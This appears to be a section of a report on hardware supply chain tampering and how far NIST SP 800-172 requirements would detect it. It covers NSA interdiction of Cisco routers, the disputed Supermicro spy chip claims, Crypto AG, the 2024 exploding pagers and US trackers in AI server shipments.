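All of this evidence comes from one agency, and the newest document is from April 2013. Since then, manufacturers have changed how they protect firmware, and the NSA has presumably changed its methods too. No comparable set of documents has leaked from the Chinese or Russian services, so little is publicly known about how often they intercept equipment. The Intercept quotes a secret 2009 assessment by US intelligence agencies that Russia could carry out supply chain operations and that China was "probably" doing so.

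There is also no public count of the NSA's interceptions. Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* noted in 2014 that it was unclear how often the agency had used the technique. The Intercept concluded that supply chain operations seem rare compared with phishing and malware sent over the internet, and that the NSA used them against isolated or complex networks. The telephone network of 2013 fits that description, since its owner had cut it off from other networks.

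US intelligence agencies acknowledged in 2009 that they had little information on supply chain compromises, largely because they lacked the access and technology to detect them reliably. The absence of reported cases from other countries is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

### Cisco's response

Cisco's public replies show how little a manufacturer can learn about equipment altered after it leaves the factory. When Der Spiegel's articles appeared in December 2013, Cisco said on its blog that it knew of no new vulnerabilities and did not work with any government to weaken its products. John Stewart, its security chief, wrote in reply to readers' comments on the post that Cisco had not known about the implant for its firewalls until Der Spiegel reported it. Cisco was only then building a tool that would let customers check those firewalls for changes.

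Cisco opened an investigation on December 30 and asked the US government and Der Spiegel for more information, but received none. It gave the result in *ネットワーキング機器の侵入に関するDer Spiegelの記事* (2013), the Japanese version of its notice to customers, which it last updated in March 2014. Engineers tested every existing ASA model, concentrating on the BIOS, operating system and applications. They also reviewed Cisco's supply chain procedures, customer support records and data from devices in working networks. They found no evidence of tampering, and Cisco closed the case.

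The result is better evidence about the design of the firewalls than about interdiction. An agency that alters a few units in transit leaves the rest of the line unaltered, so testing each model would find nothing unless Cisco happened to test one of the altered units. Support records might reveal a fault that many customers share, but probably not a problem in a handful of devices that otherwise work normally. Cisco also did not test the older PIX line because it no longer supported those products.

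After Greenwald's book appeared in May 2014, Cisco published *Customer Recommendations*, a guide to securing networks. In it, Cisco concluded that the newsletter article identified no specific Cisco products, described no interdiction or implant techniques, and revealed no new vulnerabilities. These conclusions match the article's text. Without these details, Cisco could not tell its customers what to look for, so it advised them to make their networks harder to attack and to monitor traffic for anything unexpected.

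John Chambers, Cisco's chief executive, wrote to President Obama on May 15, "We simply cannot operate this way" (Scuiletti, 2014, *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance*). He asked for "rules of the road" to limit what governments do to products on their way to customers. Five days later, he told reporters that if the allegations were true, the photograph could very likely show a training exercise (Network Computing, 2014, *NSA Reports Prompt Chambers To Ask Obama For Changes*). He offered no evidence for this, and a training exercise would not explain the Syrian case.

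### What decoy addresses protect against

In March 2015, Stewart told a conference in Melbourne that Cisco shipped equipment for its most worried customers to addresses unconnected to them, so an agency looking for a particular customer's name on a label would not find it. "You'd have to target all of them," he said, according to The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015). Some customers drove to a distributor to collect their hardware instead.

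If the label no longer identifies the victim, the attacker has to open many more boxes, which takes more work and increases the chance that some other customer finds an implant. But an attacker can also find a shipment in other ways.

| How the attacker finds the equipment | What a decoy address does |
|---|---|
| Reads labels, customs forms or a carrier's records | Hides the customer, unless the decoy address becomes known |
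| Reads the buyer's or the seller's email and order records | Little, because the order may reveal both the customer and the decoy |
| Recognizes an unusual order by its size or contents | Little, and a large delivery to an empty house may attract attention |
| Alters equipment before the seller addresses it | Nothing |
| Follows the equipment from the decoy address to the customer | Nothing, and this last trip may have no tracking record |

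The NSA's 2013 operation belongs in the second row because the analysts started from the order and had access to computers connected with it. Readers of the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog raised several of the other weaknesses within hours of his post *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015). Their comments included the possibility that the agency was already tampering with equipment at the factory.

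Collecting equipment in person removes the last carrier. It does not help if the attacker reached the equipment on its way to the distributor.

Decoys also make provenance harder to maintain, because a shipping record with a false recipient is not valid on its own. A contractor could keep a private record that links the decoy to the real delivery, but would have to protect that record as carefully as the shipment. The method would work poorly for large AI orders, because they are easy to recognize regardless of the label.

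There is no public evidence of whether the decoys worked. Stewart acknowledged that some risk would always remain, and he said Cisco had no control over equipment once it handed it to a courier. CIO reported that when he was asked whether Cisco had ever found strange hardware in its products, he replied that it couldn't have, because only the NSA would know for sure.

His answer was too pessimistic in one respect. Cisco has the design of every board it sells, so it can notice an extra part without knowing what an implant looks like. But it needs to have the altered board, and if the routers it searched came from its own stock, they had never been through the NSA's workshop.

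### What the requirements would have caught

A contractor could have complied fully with SP 800-172's requirement on component authenticity (03.17.03E) and still installed one of the intercepted routers, because the routers were not counterfeit. Cisco builds anti-counterfeiting chips into its products, but if the attacker left the chip alone, it would correctly confirm that the router was genuine.

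Notification agreements under 03.17.01E would not have helped either. Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA* quotes a statement by Mark Chandler, Cisco's general counsel, that the company tells customers when it learns of a vulnerability. But Cisco learned about the firewall implant from a magazine, and even then could not find out which customers might have it.

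Inspection under 03.17.02E had a better chance of detecting the tampering, depending on when the contractor inspects. If it opens equipment only when certain signs appear, it relies on the evidence that repackaging is meant to remove. Of the signs NIST suggests, only a change in packaging could apply to an interdicted router, and the NSA and its partner went to some trouble to duplicate the packaging in 2013.

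Random inspection does not require signs of tampering, but it can miss an altered device. If a contractor receives 40 routers, one of them altered, and opens four at random, it has a 10% chance of opening the altered one. If the inspector would recognize the alteration half the time, the chance of detecting it falls to 5%.

Opening every router on delivery and comparing it with a reference sample might have exposed an added part on the board. This would have been less effective against altered firmware, because Cisco was still developing an integrity check for ASA customers in March 2014, nearly four years after the newsletter. Before then, even a careful buyer of those firewalls had little evidence beyond the device's own report of its firmware.

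Before installation, the most promising sign of tampering was probably a delay in delivery. Each shipment went to a secret location, where people had to open it, work on it and repack it. A contractor with a record of every handover might have noticed an unexplained gap of a day or two. But international freight often has such gaps, so most inspections they triggered would have found nothing. A customs service or carrier that cooperated with the agency could also have supplied an innocent reason for the delay.

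Once installed, the Syrian beacon had to contact the NSA to be useful, so someone monitoring the network could in principle have seen it. Cisco's advice to monitor traffic was therefore reasonable, provided that a separate device kept the records, since an altered router could leave its own connections out of its logs. On a national backbone, one small connection among millions would be very hard to notice. It would be easier to notice on a small, separate network where a contractor keeps its sensitive data, because a router there has few reasons to contact an unknown address. The contractor would still have to keep monitoring for as long as the router was in service.

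## The disputed claim of spy chips on Supermicro server boards

The NSA documents describe equipment altered after it left the factory. The best-known claim about tampering inside a factory is much less certain. On October 4, 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that operatives from a unit of China's People's Liberation Army had put tiny chips on Supermicro server motherboards while contractors in China were making the boards. The companies Bloomberg named as victims denied the report in detail. Bloomberg stood by it and published a second, more detailed report in February 2021, but by then nobody had shown the public an altered board.

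Researchers have since demonstrated that a chip of this kind could work. Whether anyone put one on a Supermicro board is a separate question.

### What Bloomberg reported

Bloomberg relied on 17 anonymous sources. According to *Modchips of the State*, a late 2018 talk by the security researcher Trammell Hudson, the sources included six current and former national security officials, three senior insiders at Apple, and two people inside Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

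The chips were supposedly first found in servers from Elemental, a video technology company that Amazon bought in 2015. In a passage that SiliconANGLE (2018) quoted, Bloomberg reported that an outside firm examined Elemental's Supermicro servers for Amazon and found a chip "not much bigger than a grain of rice" that was not in the board's design. Bloomberg's sources said that the chips were connected to the servers' BMCs. They also said that Amazon told the US authorities, searched its own network and found more chips in a Beijing data center.

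Apple supposedly found the chips in its servers in the summer of 2015 and told the FBI. One official said almost 30 companies were affected, including a major bank and government contractors. HSToday recounted that two officials said the tampering happened during manufacturing. In a follow-up story, Bloomberg reported that a large US telecommunications company had found an implant in the network hardware of a Supermicro server.

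The 2021 report had different sources. According to the extract in Schneier (2021), *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials told Bloomberg that the US government had been scrutinizing China's use of Supermicro products for much of the past decade. Five of them described an FBI counterintelligence investigation that began around 2012, in which agents monitored a small group of Supermicro workers. The FBI had warrants under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows secret surveillance of suspected foreign agents.

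### What the companies denied

| What Bloomberg reported | What the company replied |
|---|---|
| An outside firm found a chip on Elemental's servers | Amazon commissioned only one outside report, which identified no altered hardware |
| Amazon found more chips in a Beijing data center | Amazon never found any, in any of its data centers |
| Apple found chips in 2015 and told the FBI | Apple never found any and never contacted the FBI about such an incident |
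| About 7,000 Supermicro servers at Apple were involved with Topsy, a search company it had bought | Topsy's data was on about 2,000, and none had malicious chips |
| The FBI investigated Supermicro workers from about 2012 | The government never contacted Supermicro about such an investigation |

The denials by Apple and Amazon carry weight because they concern the companies' own actions. Apple would know whether its engineers had found a chip and called the FBI. It repeated its denial in a letter to Congress, where a knowingly false statement could have exposed executives to prosecution. Apple (2018) also said it was under no gag order. AWS's chief information security officer was equally specific in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*, and added that Bloomberg had admitted never seeing the outside report on Elemental.

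Apple's explanation for the mix-up was that in 2016 it had found an infected driver, software that operates a device, on one Supermicro server in a laboratory. It had concluded that the infection was accidental. This might explain a confused story about Apple, but not the claims about Amazon.

Apple's certainty that it never found a chip does not establish that there was none. According to its statement, Apple checks new servers for security vulnerabilities and updates all their firmware before use. This might overwrite altered firmware, but it would leave an added part on the board. Apple also investigated each time Bloomberg contacted it, but a senior engineer involved said that it had no suspect chip or motherboard to examine. "We were given nothing," the engineer said, according to Gizmodo. The engineers were searching for an object that nobody outside Bloomberg's sources could describe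 with confidence.

### What officials said

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) responded within two days. Both said they had "no reason to doubt" the companies, as CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* reported. These statements support the companies but are not inspection findings.

Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, went further the following week, saying that he had searched for evidence with "pretty great access" and had no lead to follow. He said companies had also searched and found nothing, and he asked anyone with knowledge of the tampering to contact the government. According to CyberScoop's *NSA official*, the companies had been looking for the chips depicted in Bloomberg's story. Bloomberg's pictures were illustrations, so a search for a matching part could have missed a real implant that looked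 different.

If officials were protecting a secret investigation, they could have declined to comment, but Joyce instead asked the public for information. Supermicro's lack of contact with the government would fit a secret investigation, since the FBI would not normally warn the people it was monitoring. But even if the FBI inquiry took place as described, agents could have had good grounds for suspicion without ever finding a chip.

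In 2021, the NSA told Bloomberg that it stood by its 2018 comments and could not confirm that the newly reported incident "ever occurred," according to Supermicro (2021). Supermicro also pointed out that several of the agencies said to be investigating it still used its products.

### The audit that Supermicro commissioned

On December 11, 2018, Supermicro (2018) told its customers that an outside investigations firm had found no evidence of malicious hardware on its motherboards. The firm tested a sample that included the type of board shown in Bloomberg's article, boards bought by companies named in the article, and newer boards. *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* (Menn, 2018) cites a person familiar with the work who identified the firm as Nardello & Co. Nardello also examined software and design files and found no unauthorized components or outgoing signals.

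Access to the design files makes this audit better evidence than most outside inspections, but Supermicro paid for it, and the company's letter does not give the number of boards tested. That number matters if an attacker altered only some of them. If one board in 100 had an implant, a random sample of 20 would have an 18% chance of including an altered board. If one in ten did, the chance would be 88%. The audit is therefore good evidence against widespread tampering with the models it covered, but poor evidence against tampering with a few chosen units.

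Bloomberg's account falls somewhere between these cases. An operation that reached almost 30 companies, some of which bought thousands of servers, would have left many altered boards in circulation, and data centers eventually sell or scrap old equipment. Schneier argued in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018) that if someone had put malicious chips on boards in large numbers, a photograph of one would already have appeared.

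### What came to light afterwards

A year after the first report, Sophos, a security company, noted that no evidence had yet emerged to support it. The 2021 report added named investigations and more sources, but Supermicro complained that Bloomberg had produced no conclusions from any of them. Its reply also covers a question that an Intel employee had raised and a retired website for downloading updates, so part of the new report evidently concerned software and not added chips. (Researchers have since found flaws in how Supermicro's servers check their firmware, but those flaws are not evidence of a spy chip.)

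Readers disagreed about how much the second report changed. Robert Hackett of Fortune thought it left more open than it settled, as the title of his article, *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions* (2021), indicates. Schneier, who had dismissed the original story, now described his disbelief in the past tense and recommended the new article for its detail.

The evidence supports Apple's and Amazon's denials that they found chips and reported them. The possibility that some smaller event lay behind the story is harder to rule out. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer whom Bloomberg had quoted in 2018, doubted its description of the attack. But he wrote in Securing Hardware's *hardware implants* that he was confident there was "some truth to the story" and that details get lost when experts explain hardware to others.

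### Whether such a chip could work

Charles Liang, Supermicro's chief executive, argued that the claim was untrue and the attack almost impossible. In a letter to customers, he wrote that an outsider would lack the complete knowledge of the board needed to make an added chip communicate with the BMC. Hudson disputed this in his talk, saying that BMCs use fairly standard components and that their makers publish the documentation.

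Hudson had built a device to test the idea. It made a BMC of the kind Supermicro uses run his code at startup. The code only displayed a message, but an attacker's code in the same place could have used the BMC's access to the rest of the server. A simulated version of the device worked about half the time, and the physical one worked about once in 80 attempts. At that rate, a server restarted monthly would run the code about once in seven years. Hudson considered the unreliability an ordinary engineering problem that a better-equipped team could solve.

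Monta Elkins, a researcher at the security company FoxGuard, demonstrated a cheaper and more practical version in 2019. He added a chip to a Cisco ASA 5505 firewall, which belongs to a product line covered in the NSA's leaked catalog. TechSpot's *Hobbyists can plant hidden spy chips on motherboards for $200* lists a $2 chip, a $150 soldering tool and a $40 microscope, which total $192. The chip would give a remote attacker "deep control" of the firewall, according to the Wired report quoted in Schneier (2019), *Adding a Hardware Backdoor to a Networked Computer*. Elkins thought most administrators would not notice it.

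Both men altered finished equipment they already had, which is closer to interdiction than to factory tampering. Their work shows that a small added part can take control of a device, but it does not show that someone could get the part onto thousands of boards during production without the manufacturer noticing.

Hudson visited a company in Guangzhou that makes bare circuit boards and a factory in Shenzhen that mounts components on them, and described several obstacles to tampering. Automated cameras compare each bare board with its design, and electrical testers check its connections, so an attacker who changed the wiring would have to defeat both. A chip between the layers of a board, which one of Bloomberg's sources described, would be even harder to add. X-ray inspection would reveal it, and its presence would have no innocent explanation.

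The attacker would also have trouble reaching only the intended victims, which is the usual drawback of factory tampering. Hudson and FitzPatrick both raised this problem, and FitzPatrick wrote that he had no solution to it.

Altering the firmware would usually be easier than adding a chip. FitzPatrick estimated that BMC firmware could provide most of what Bloomberg described, just as stealthily and at far lower cost. NCC Group's *much ado about hardware implants* similarly notes that an attacker could leave old firmware with known flaws on a server and pass it off as carelessness. But the attacker would still need a way into the management network to use those flaws. A buyer can also replace firmware, as Apple does before it puts a server into use, whereas an added chip stays on the board. An attacker who expected the buyer to do this might find the chip worth the extra work.

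US intelligence agencies believed that China could attack computers through their firmware. According to The Intercept, the Defense Intelligence Agency described China's ability to exploit startup firmware on an internal wiki as "a qualitative leap forward". A 2012 version of another page on the wiki appears to refer to malicious startup firmware from the Chinese military. These entries make a Chinese attack on servers more plausible, but they do not mention Supermicro boards or added chips.

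Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, judged the reported attack technically plausible when the story appeared. By January 2019 he had concluded that the story was false but still thought such an attack would have worked.

### What evidence would settle the claim

One altered board would be stronger evidence than many more anonymous sources. But investigators would need other kinds of evidence to interpret it, each of which would help answer a different part of the question.

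| Evidence | What it could show | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A recovered board with the suspect part in place | That the part exists, and where it connects | Whether it is malicious |
| Laboratory analysis of the part | What it does | Who put it there |
| The maker's drawings and parts list for that version of the board | Whether the part belongs | Whether someone had altered the drawings too |
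| A reference sample | Whether the board differs from a unit known to be clean | Whether the difference is an ordinary revision |
| A custody record, and other boards from the same batch | Whether the change probably happened in the factory or in transit | Who ordered it |

A photograph alone would not be enough evidence. Hardware researchers matched the part in Bloomberg's illustration to a component from mobile phones, and FitzPatrick was fairly sure that the real implant, if there was one, was something else. He has also warned that people easily mistake ordinary parts for implants. A manufacturer may put two pieces of silicon in one package for convenience, or add a chip to stop counterfeiters, and either may look like an implant to an inspector who hasn't seen it before.

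The investigators would also have to establish that the board came from the victim's data center and that nobody altered it after removal. Elkins's firewall shows that an owner with less than $200 of equipment could produce a board with a working implant, so the board alone would not prove that a factory was responsible. Finding the same implant on unopened boards from the same batch would be much stronger evidence.

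### Why a buyer cannot recognize an added part

Suppose a company buys two servers of the same model six months apart, and the second has a small part that the first lacks. The maker may have fixed a design fault or switched to a supplier whose component needs an extra part beside it. A technician may have repaired the board before shipping, or an attacker may have added the part. The buyer cannot tell which of these happened just by comparing the two boards.

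According to Hudson, Supermicro leaves unused places for components on its boards so that it can build several versions from one layout or choose between parts. It is therefore normal for one board to have a component where another has an empty place, and an outside tester has trouble knowing which differences are intentional.

Sophia d'Antoine, of the security firm River Loop Security, ran into this problem when she examined a Supermicro board after Bloomberg's report. She found printed labels that did not match the installed parts, and at least one component sitting where the board had only a test point. An X-ray showed that it was an inductor, a simple coil of the kind found on most boards. Most buyers lack the laboratory equipment that the firm used to clear the suspicious part. River Loop Security (2018) later published its method for checking hardware with very limited information.

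The maker's drawings and parts list, which show where each component goes and what it is, would have resolved each of these oddities faster. But Supermicro treats its designs as trade secrets and lets no single employee, team or contractor see all of a board's design. Liang presented this as protection against tampering. It does make tampering harder for an insider, but it also stops customers from checking what they have bought. Hudson argued for publishing designs instead and pointed to the Open Compute Project, a group that shares data center hardware designs. Its servers come with full drawings and parts lists that customers can compare with the delivered board.

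Like a maker's pedigree records, drawings might include the extra part if the attacker changed the design before production. A buyer would then need a specialist to check whether each part has a legitimate purpose.

Comparing a board with a reference sample avoids the need for drawings, but it is hard to know whether the sample is clean. FitzPatrick told The Intercept that only destructive testing against a "gold standard" could show that a server is truly clean, and that defining this standard is "difficult to impossible." A recent sample from the same factory may share the implant, while one from a year earlier is more likely to differ because of legitimate revisions. A practical compromise is to buy several units from different sellers and production dates, then ask the maker to explain every difference. Companies that design their own boards have an easier job, and Apple now images the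 boards of its AI servers during production.

### How the inspection requirement would apply

A contractor following requirement 03.17.02E might reasonably have treated Bloomberg's story as a reason for an extra inspection. But the requirement does not specify what to compare the equipment with, so a technician could open a Supermicro server, find nothing that looked out of place and record the inspection as complete, even if one of the components was a spy chip.

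More effort would not necessarily have produced a better answer. FitzPatrick noted in Securing Hardware's *Do I Have a Hardware Implant?* that nobody had published technical signs for recognizing the alleged implant. He wrote that an experienced person might notice something odd, but the result "won't be conclusive." A careful inspector might therefore report several suspicious parts on a normal board. The contractor would have to ask Supermicro about each one and could not independently check the reply.

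The signs NIST suggests as triggers for inspection would probably not have pointed to tampering during normal production. Under a notification agreement, Supermicro would have given its customers the same denial it gave the public.

An agency could fix part of this in its contract by requiring the contractor to compare each board with the maker's drawings for that exact version, or with reference samples from at least two production batches, and to keep photographs of both. The contract could also require a written explanation for every difference and laboratory analysis of any part the maker could not explain. Supermicro would have to give contractors information it now protects as a trade secret, or let an independent laboratory hold it on their behalf. The pedigree requirement, 03.17.05E, could support this if the agency selected it and specified the drawings when filling in its blanks.

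## Equipment sold by companies the attacker controlled: Crypto AG and the 2024 pagers

An attacker who controls the seller can tamper with equipment without diverting a shipment or recruiting someone inside a factory. In 1970 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and went on selling weakened machines to governments. In 2024 Israel set off explosives in pagers and radios that it had sold to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, through companies posing as ordinary suppliers.

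### How the CIA came to own a cipher company

Crypto AG's founder, Boris Hagelin, supplied the US Army with portable cipher machines during the Second World War. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) describes what followed, using a classified CIA history from 2004 and an oral history that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1951 | Hagelin agrees to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approves |
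| 1960 | The CIA pays him $855,000 to renew the agreement |
| 1967 | Crypto AG releases an electronic machine whose inner workings the NSA designed |
| 1970 | The CIA and the BND buy the company for about $5.75 million, in equal shares |
| 1993 | The CIA buys out the BND for $17 million |
| 2018 | The CIA sells off the company's assets, according to current and former officials |

A Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners behind shell companies and bearer shares, which required no names in the registration documents. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement.

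According to the files, more than 120 countries used Crypto AG's equipment between the 1950s and the 2000s. The files list at least 62 customers, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. At times in the 1980s, the machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

An electronic cipher machine scrambles a message with a stream of characters that should look random. In the weakened machines, the stream repeated often enough for the NSA to find the pattern, which at times cut months of codebreaking to seconds. The NSA still had to intercept the messages itself, and the machines made no connections of their own. A customer who watched for unexpected connections, as Cisco later advised its customers to do, would therefore have found none.

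Crypto AG always made at least two versions of its products. Friendly governments got the secure one and everyone else got the weak one.

### How strong the evidence is

This case is much better documented than the Supermicro story. The CIA and the BND declined to comment, but US and German officials did not dispute that the histories were authentic. GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, then investigated. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), confirms from Swiss intelligence files that American and German services owned the company and that it exported weak devices. The committee also obtained the CIA history and had no doubt that it was genuine, although some of the history's details about Switzerland were demonstrably wrong.

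Both histories come from the services that ran the operation and probably make it look better than it was. The CIA's account also has little detail on the period after 1993, so the evidence for the later years comes mostly from Miller's interviews.

### What suspicious customers and employees could establish

Several people came close to the truth. Miller recounts that two Crypto AG engineers, Mengia Caflisch and Juerg Spoerndli, tested one model and concluded that they could break its code by comparing only 100 characters of scrambled text with the original message. Caflisch later designed an encryption method so strong that the NSA feared it could not read the messages. The company built it into 50 machines before executives noticed. They sold those machines to banks and put the weak method back into the rest of the production run.

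According to the BND history, the weakened designs should not be detectable by the usual statistical tests, and any weakness that was found should be mistakable for human error. Argentina suspected its machines after the Falklands War in 1982. Crypto AG sent its scientific adviser, who was working with the CIA. He blamed an older voice scrambler, and Argentina kept buying. Iran held a Crypto AG salesman for nine months from 1992, but resumed its purchases almost immediately after releasing him.

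Even a Swiss federal police investigation could not establish whether Crypto AG was weakening its machines. In 1977 the company's former head of research and development told the police that American and German intelligence owned the firm and that it was deliberately weakening machines for export. Specialists from the army's signals office recommended getting a suspect machine from abroad, which took until 1982. In 1983 they could neither prove nor rule out tampering, but they found that the machine's circuits did not match its user documentation.

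The police investigated again in 1994, after the salesman went public. They questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company, but only two could describe any alleged tampering. They traced the company's ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German money in it, and in May 1995 they reported that they had not found the true owners. By then the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known for more than a year who the owners were. According to GPDel, it told the police that it had no sign of foreign services behind the company. It did not tell the truth to the minister responsible for the army either.

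### The pagers and radios

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers used by Hezbollah exploded across Lebanon and in parts of Syria. Handheld radios exploded the next day, some of them near funerals for people killed by the pagers. Within days, Lebanon's health ministry had counted at least 37 dead, two of them children, and about 3,000 wounded. In November, a spokesman for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu confirmed that Netanyahu had approved the operation.

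The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. Its founder said that Gold Apollo had not made them and had licensed its brand to BAC Consulting, a company registered in Budapest. Hungary's government said that BAC was a trading intermediary with no factory in Hungary and that the pagers had never been in the country. BAC's chief executive told NBC News that she was only an intermediary. Bulgaria's security agency investigated a second company, registered in Sofia, and found that no such pagers had passed through Bulgaria.

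The radios carried the name of Icom, a Japanese manufacturer. Icom said it had stopped making that model about ten years earlier. It could not confirm that it had shipped the radios, because they lacked its anti-counterfeiting hologram seal.

Most of the rest comes from journalists who relied on unnamed officials, and parts of it may be wrong or may serve those officials' interests.

| Reported claim | Basis |
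|---|---|
| BAC and at least two other companies were Israeli fronts | Intelligence officers who spoke to the New York Times |
| Hezbollah ordered about 5,000 pagers, which arrived in the months before the attack | A Lebanese security source who spoke to Reuters |
| The seller kept lowering the price until Hezbollah's buyer accepted | A source who spoke to Reuters |
| Gold Apollo did not know what its brand was being used for | Two disguised former Israeli agents on CBS's *60 Minutes* |
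| The radios reached Lebanon from 2015, or only about five months before the attack | Israeli officials for the first date, a Lebanese source for the second |

Accounts of Hezbollah's checks also come from unnamed sources. Reuters reported that the group put pagers through airport-style security scanners when they arrived, to see if any set off an alarm, and found nothing suspicious. Israeli officials told the Washington Post that they believed Hezbollah had also taken some pagers apart and might have X-rayed them. If these reports are right, Hezbollah inspected the pagers more thoroughly than many companies inspect new servers. A contractor that did the same and kept records could probably show an assessor that it met SP 800-172's inspection requirement.

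### Provenance when the seller writes the record

The provenance requirement (03.17.04E) calls for a valid record of a component's origin and changes. For a Crypto AG machine, that record could have been entirely accurate, because the company designed the machine, made it in Switzerland and shipped it to the customer without anyone opening the crate on the way. The risk came from the company's owners, and a component's record need not include its maker's shareholders. An agency could ask for ownership information in the contract, but a supplier set up like Crypto AG would name a Liechtenstein foundation, and the Swiss police traced Crypto AG's ownership no further than that.

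Hagelin cooperated with US intelligence for almost two decades while he still owned Crypto AG, so checking the company's ownership before 1970 would also have missed the cooperation, even with an accurate shareholder register.

A buyer who asked Gold Apollo whether BAC had a license would have been told, truthfully, that it did. But the license only showed that BAC could use the name. To learn who built the pagers and where, the buyer would have had to ask for a factory address and visit it. Reuters also found that the sellers had created web pages and online shops for one of the components, so a buyer who searched for it would have found an apparently ordinary product. That search would not have validated the component's record, because the sellers also controlled those sources.

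If the radios were counterfeit, the component authenticity requirement (03.17.03E) would have had a fair chance of stopping them, since the model was long out of production and the seals were missing. The pagers would have met that requirement, because their maker had permission to use the brand.

### Pedigree without a clean version

The pedigree requirement (03.17.05E) also covers what is inside a product, but most of the evidence comes from the maker. Crypto AG could have given every customer a correct firmware hash for the weakened design, and each machine would have matched it. The seller of the pagers could also have supplied a parts list that matched the pagers.

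A reference sample would not have helped much either, because a customer's machines all matched one another. Secure machines existed, and after Caflisch's episode some units of one model were strong while others were weak, but a foreign ministry would have had to borrow a bank's machine to see the difference. Even then, the company could have described the two as different versions for different markets. Press accounts suggest that Israel had the pager model made for this operation, so there may have been no clean unit to compare.

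The most promising evidence in either case came from Swiss specialists, who found that a machine's circuits did not match its documentation. A pedigree check should make the same comparison. But the specialists took four years to get from their first recommendation to their conclusion, and the result was still ambiguous because a carelessly written manual would explain the mismatch equally well.

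GPDel found that Crypto AG never sold weak devices to the Swiss authorities. It considered it important that the authorities could test the devices and even influence their design. They also had an advantage over other customers because Swiss intelligence had learned how the weak versions worked. Another Swiss company, however, sold insecure devices to the government. The committee concluded that a government needs its own cryptologists and a domestic supplier, preferably one whose owners are proven to be domestic.

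### Whether an AI developer is in the same position

One objection is that these operations worked on buyers with few alternatives. The Diplomat's *What the Tale of Crypto AG Reveals* (2020) notes that many of the company's customers had declined to develop their own cipher equipment, while the Soviet Union and China used their own and did not buy from Crypto AG. Hezbollah, which the United States and others list as a terrorist organization, could not order openly from a large electronics company. It had to deal with intermediaries and could hardly ask a government to investigate them. An AI developer can buy from well-known companies, audit their factories and sue them.

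The objection is right about Hezbollah but weaker for Crypto AG, whose customers were mostly governments that could buy openly. The CIA was also partly responsible for their lack of choice. Miller describes payments to help Crypto AG win contracts ahead of newer rivals, smear campaigns against competitors, and the CIA's later secret purchase of a second encryption company and support for a third. A suspicious customer that switched suppliers might have moved to another company the CIA owned.

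Only a handful of firms make accelerators, high-bandwidth memory and server boards, so even an AI developer with a large budget has little choice of supplier. A developer that designs its own accelerator still usually depends on TSMC and the same memory makers. An AI developer therefore cannot avoid a supplier it distrusts in the way that the Soviet Union avoided Crypto AG.

These suppliers face far more scrutiny than a consultancy in Budapest, though. Nvidia and TSMC publish audited accounts and have tens of thousands of employees. Outside researchers take their products apart, and rival governments have strong reasons to look for faults. Crypto AG had a little over 250 employees in the 1970s, and even there, several worked out that something was wrong. A weakness built into every accelerator would have to go unnoticed by many more engineers and by every customer. This makes a secretly hostile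 Nvidia much less plausible than a secretly hostile Crypto AG.

Scrutiny by outside researchers protects a developer less when its supplier can make a separate version for it. Crypto AG sold its weak machines only to selected customers, and contract manufacturers already build large AI orders to one customer's specification. Researchers who examine an ordinary server would not find a change made only to one of those orders. Comparing the developer's hardware with units bought from other sellers would also help less, because its custom parts would have no equivalent on the open market.

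The pager case is a closer match for purchases of a cluster's smaller parts, such as power supplies, cables and replacement network cards. Developers may buy these in a hurry from dealers, and the company whose familiar brand is on the box may only have licensed its name. The developer should find out which factory made the parts and confirm it with both the brand's owner and the factory, using contact details that did not come from the dealer. A very low price from an unknown dealer is a reason to check more carefully, even when the brand's owner confirms the license.

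## US trackers hidden in shipments of AI servers

US authorities have hidden location trackers in shipments of AI servers that they suspected smugglers would divert to China, Reuters reported in August 2025. The trackers were a law enforcement tool, and none of Reuters' sources described one that could read a server's data or control the machine. But whoever installed them had physical access to the servers between the factory and the buyer and, in at least one reported case, put trackers inside the machines.

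### What Reuters reported

The Citizen's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports that two people with direct knowledge of the tactic told Reuters the trackers go only into selected shipments under investigation. The trackers show whether servers reach a place that US export rules forbid, and they can help prosecutors build cases. Five other people, who work in the AI server supply chain, said the practice involved servers from manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro that contained Nvidia and AMD chips. Reuters named none of the seven.

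The five said the trackers were usually in the packaging. Two of them described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips that had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro servers, and said some of the larger trackers were about the size of a smartphone.

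The supply chain sources did not know who had installed the trackers or where along the route. Reuters could not determine how often the authorities had used trackers in chip cases or when they began. Its sources said the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, is typically involved, and Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI may take part. Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI declined to comment, and the Commerce Department did not respond. The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* noted that the government had not officially confirmed the practice.

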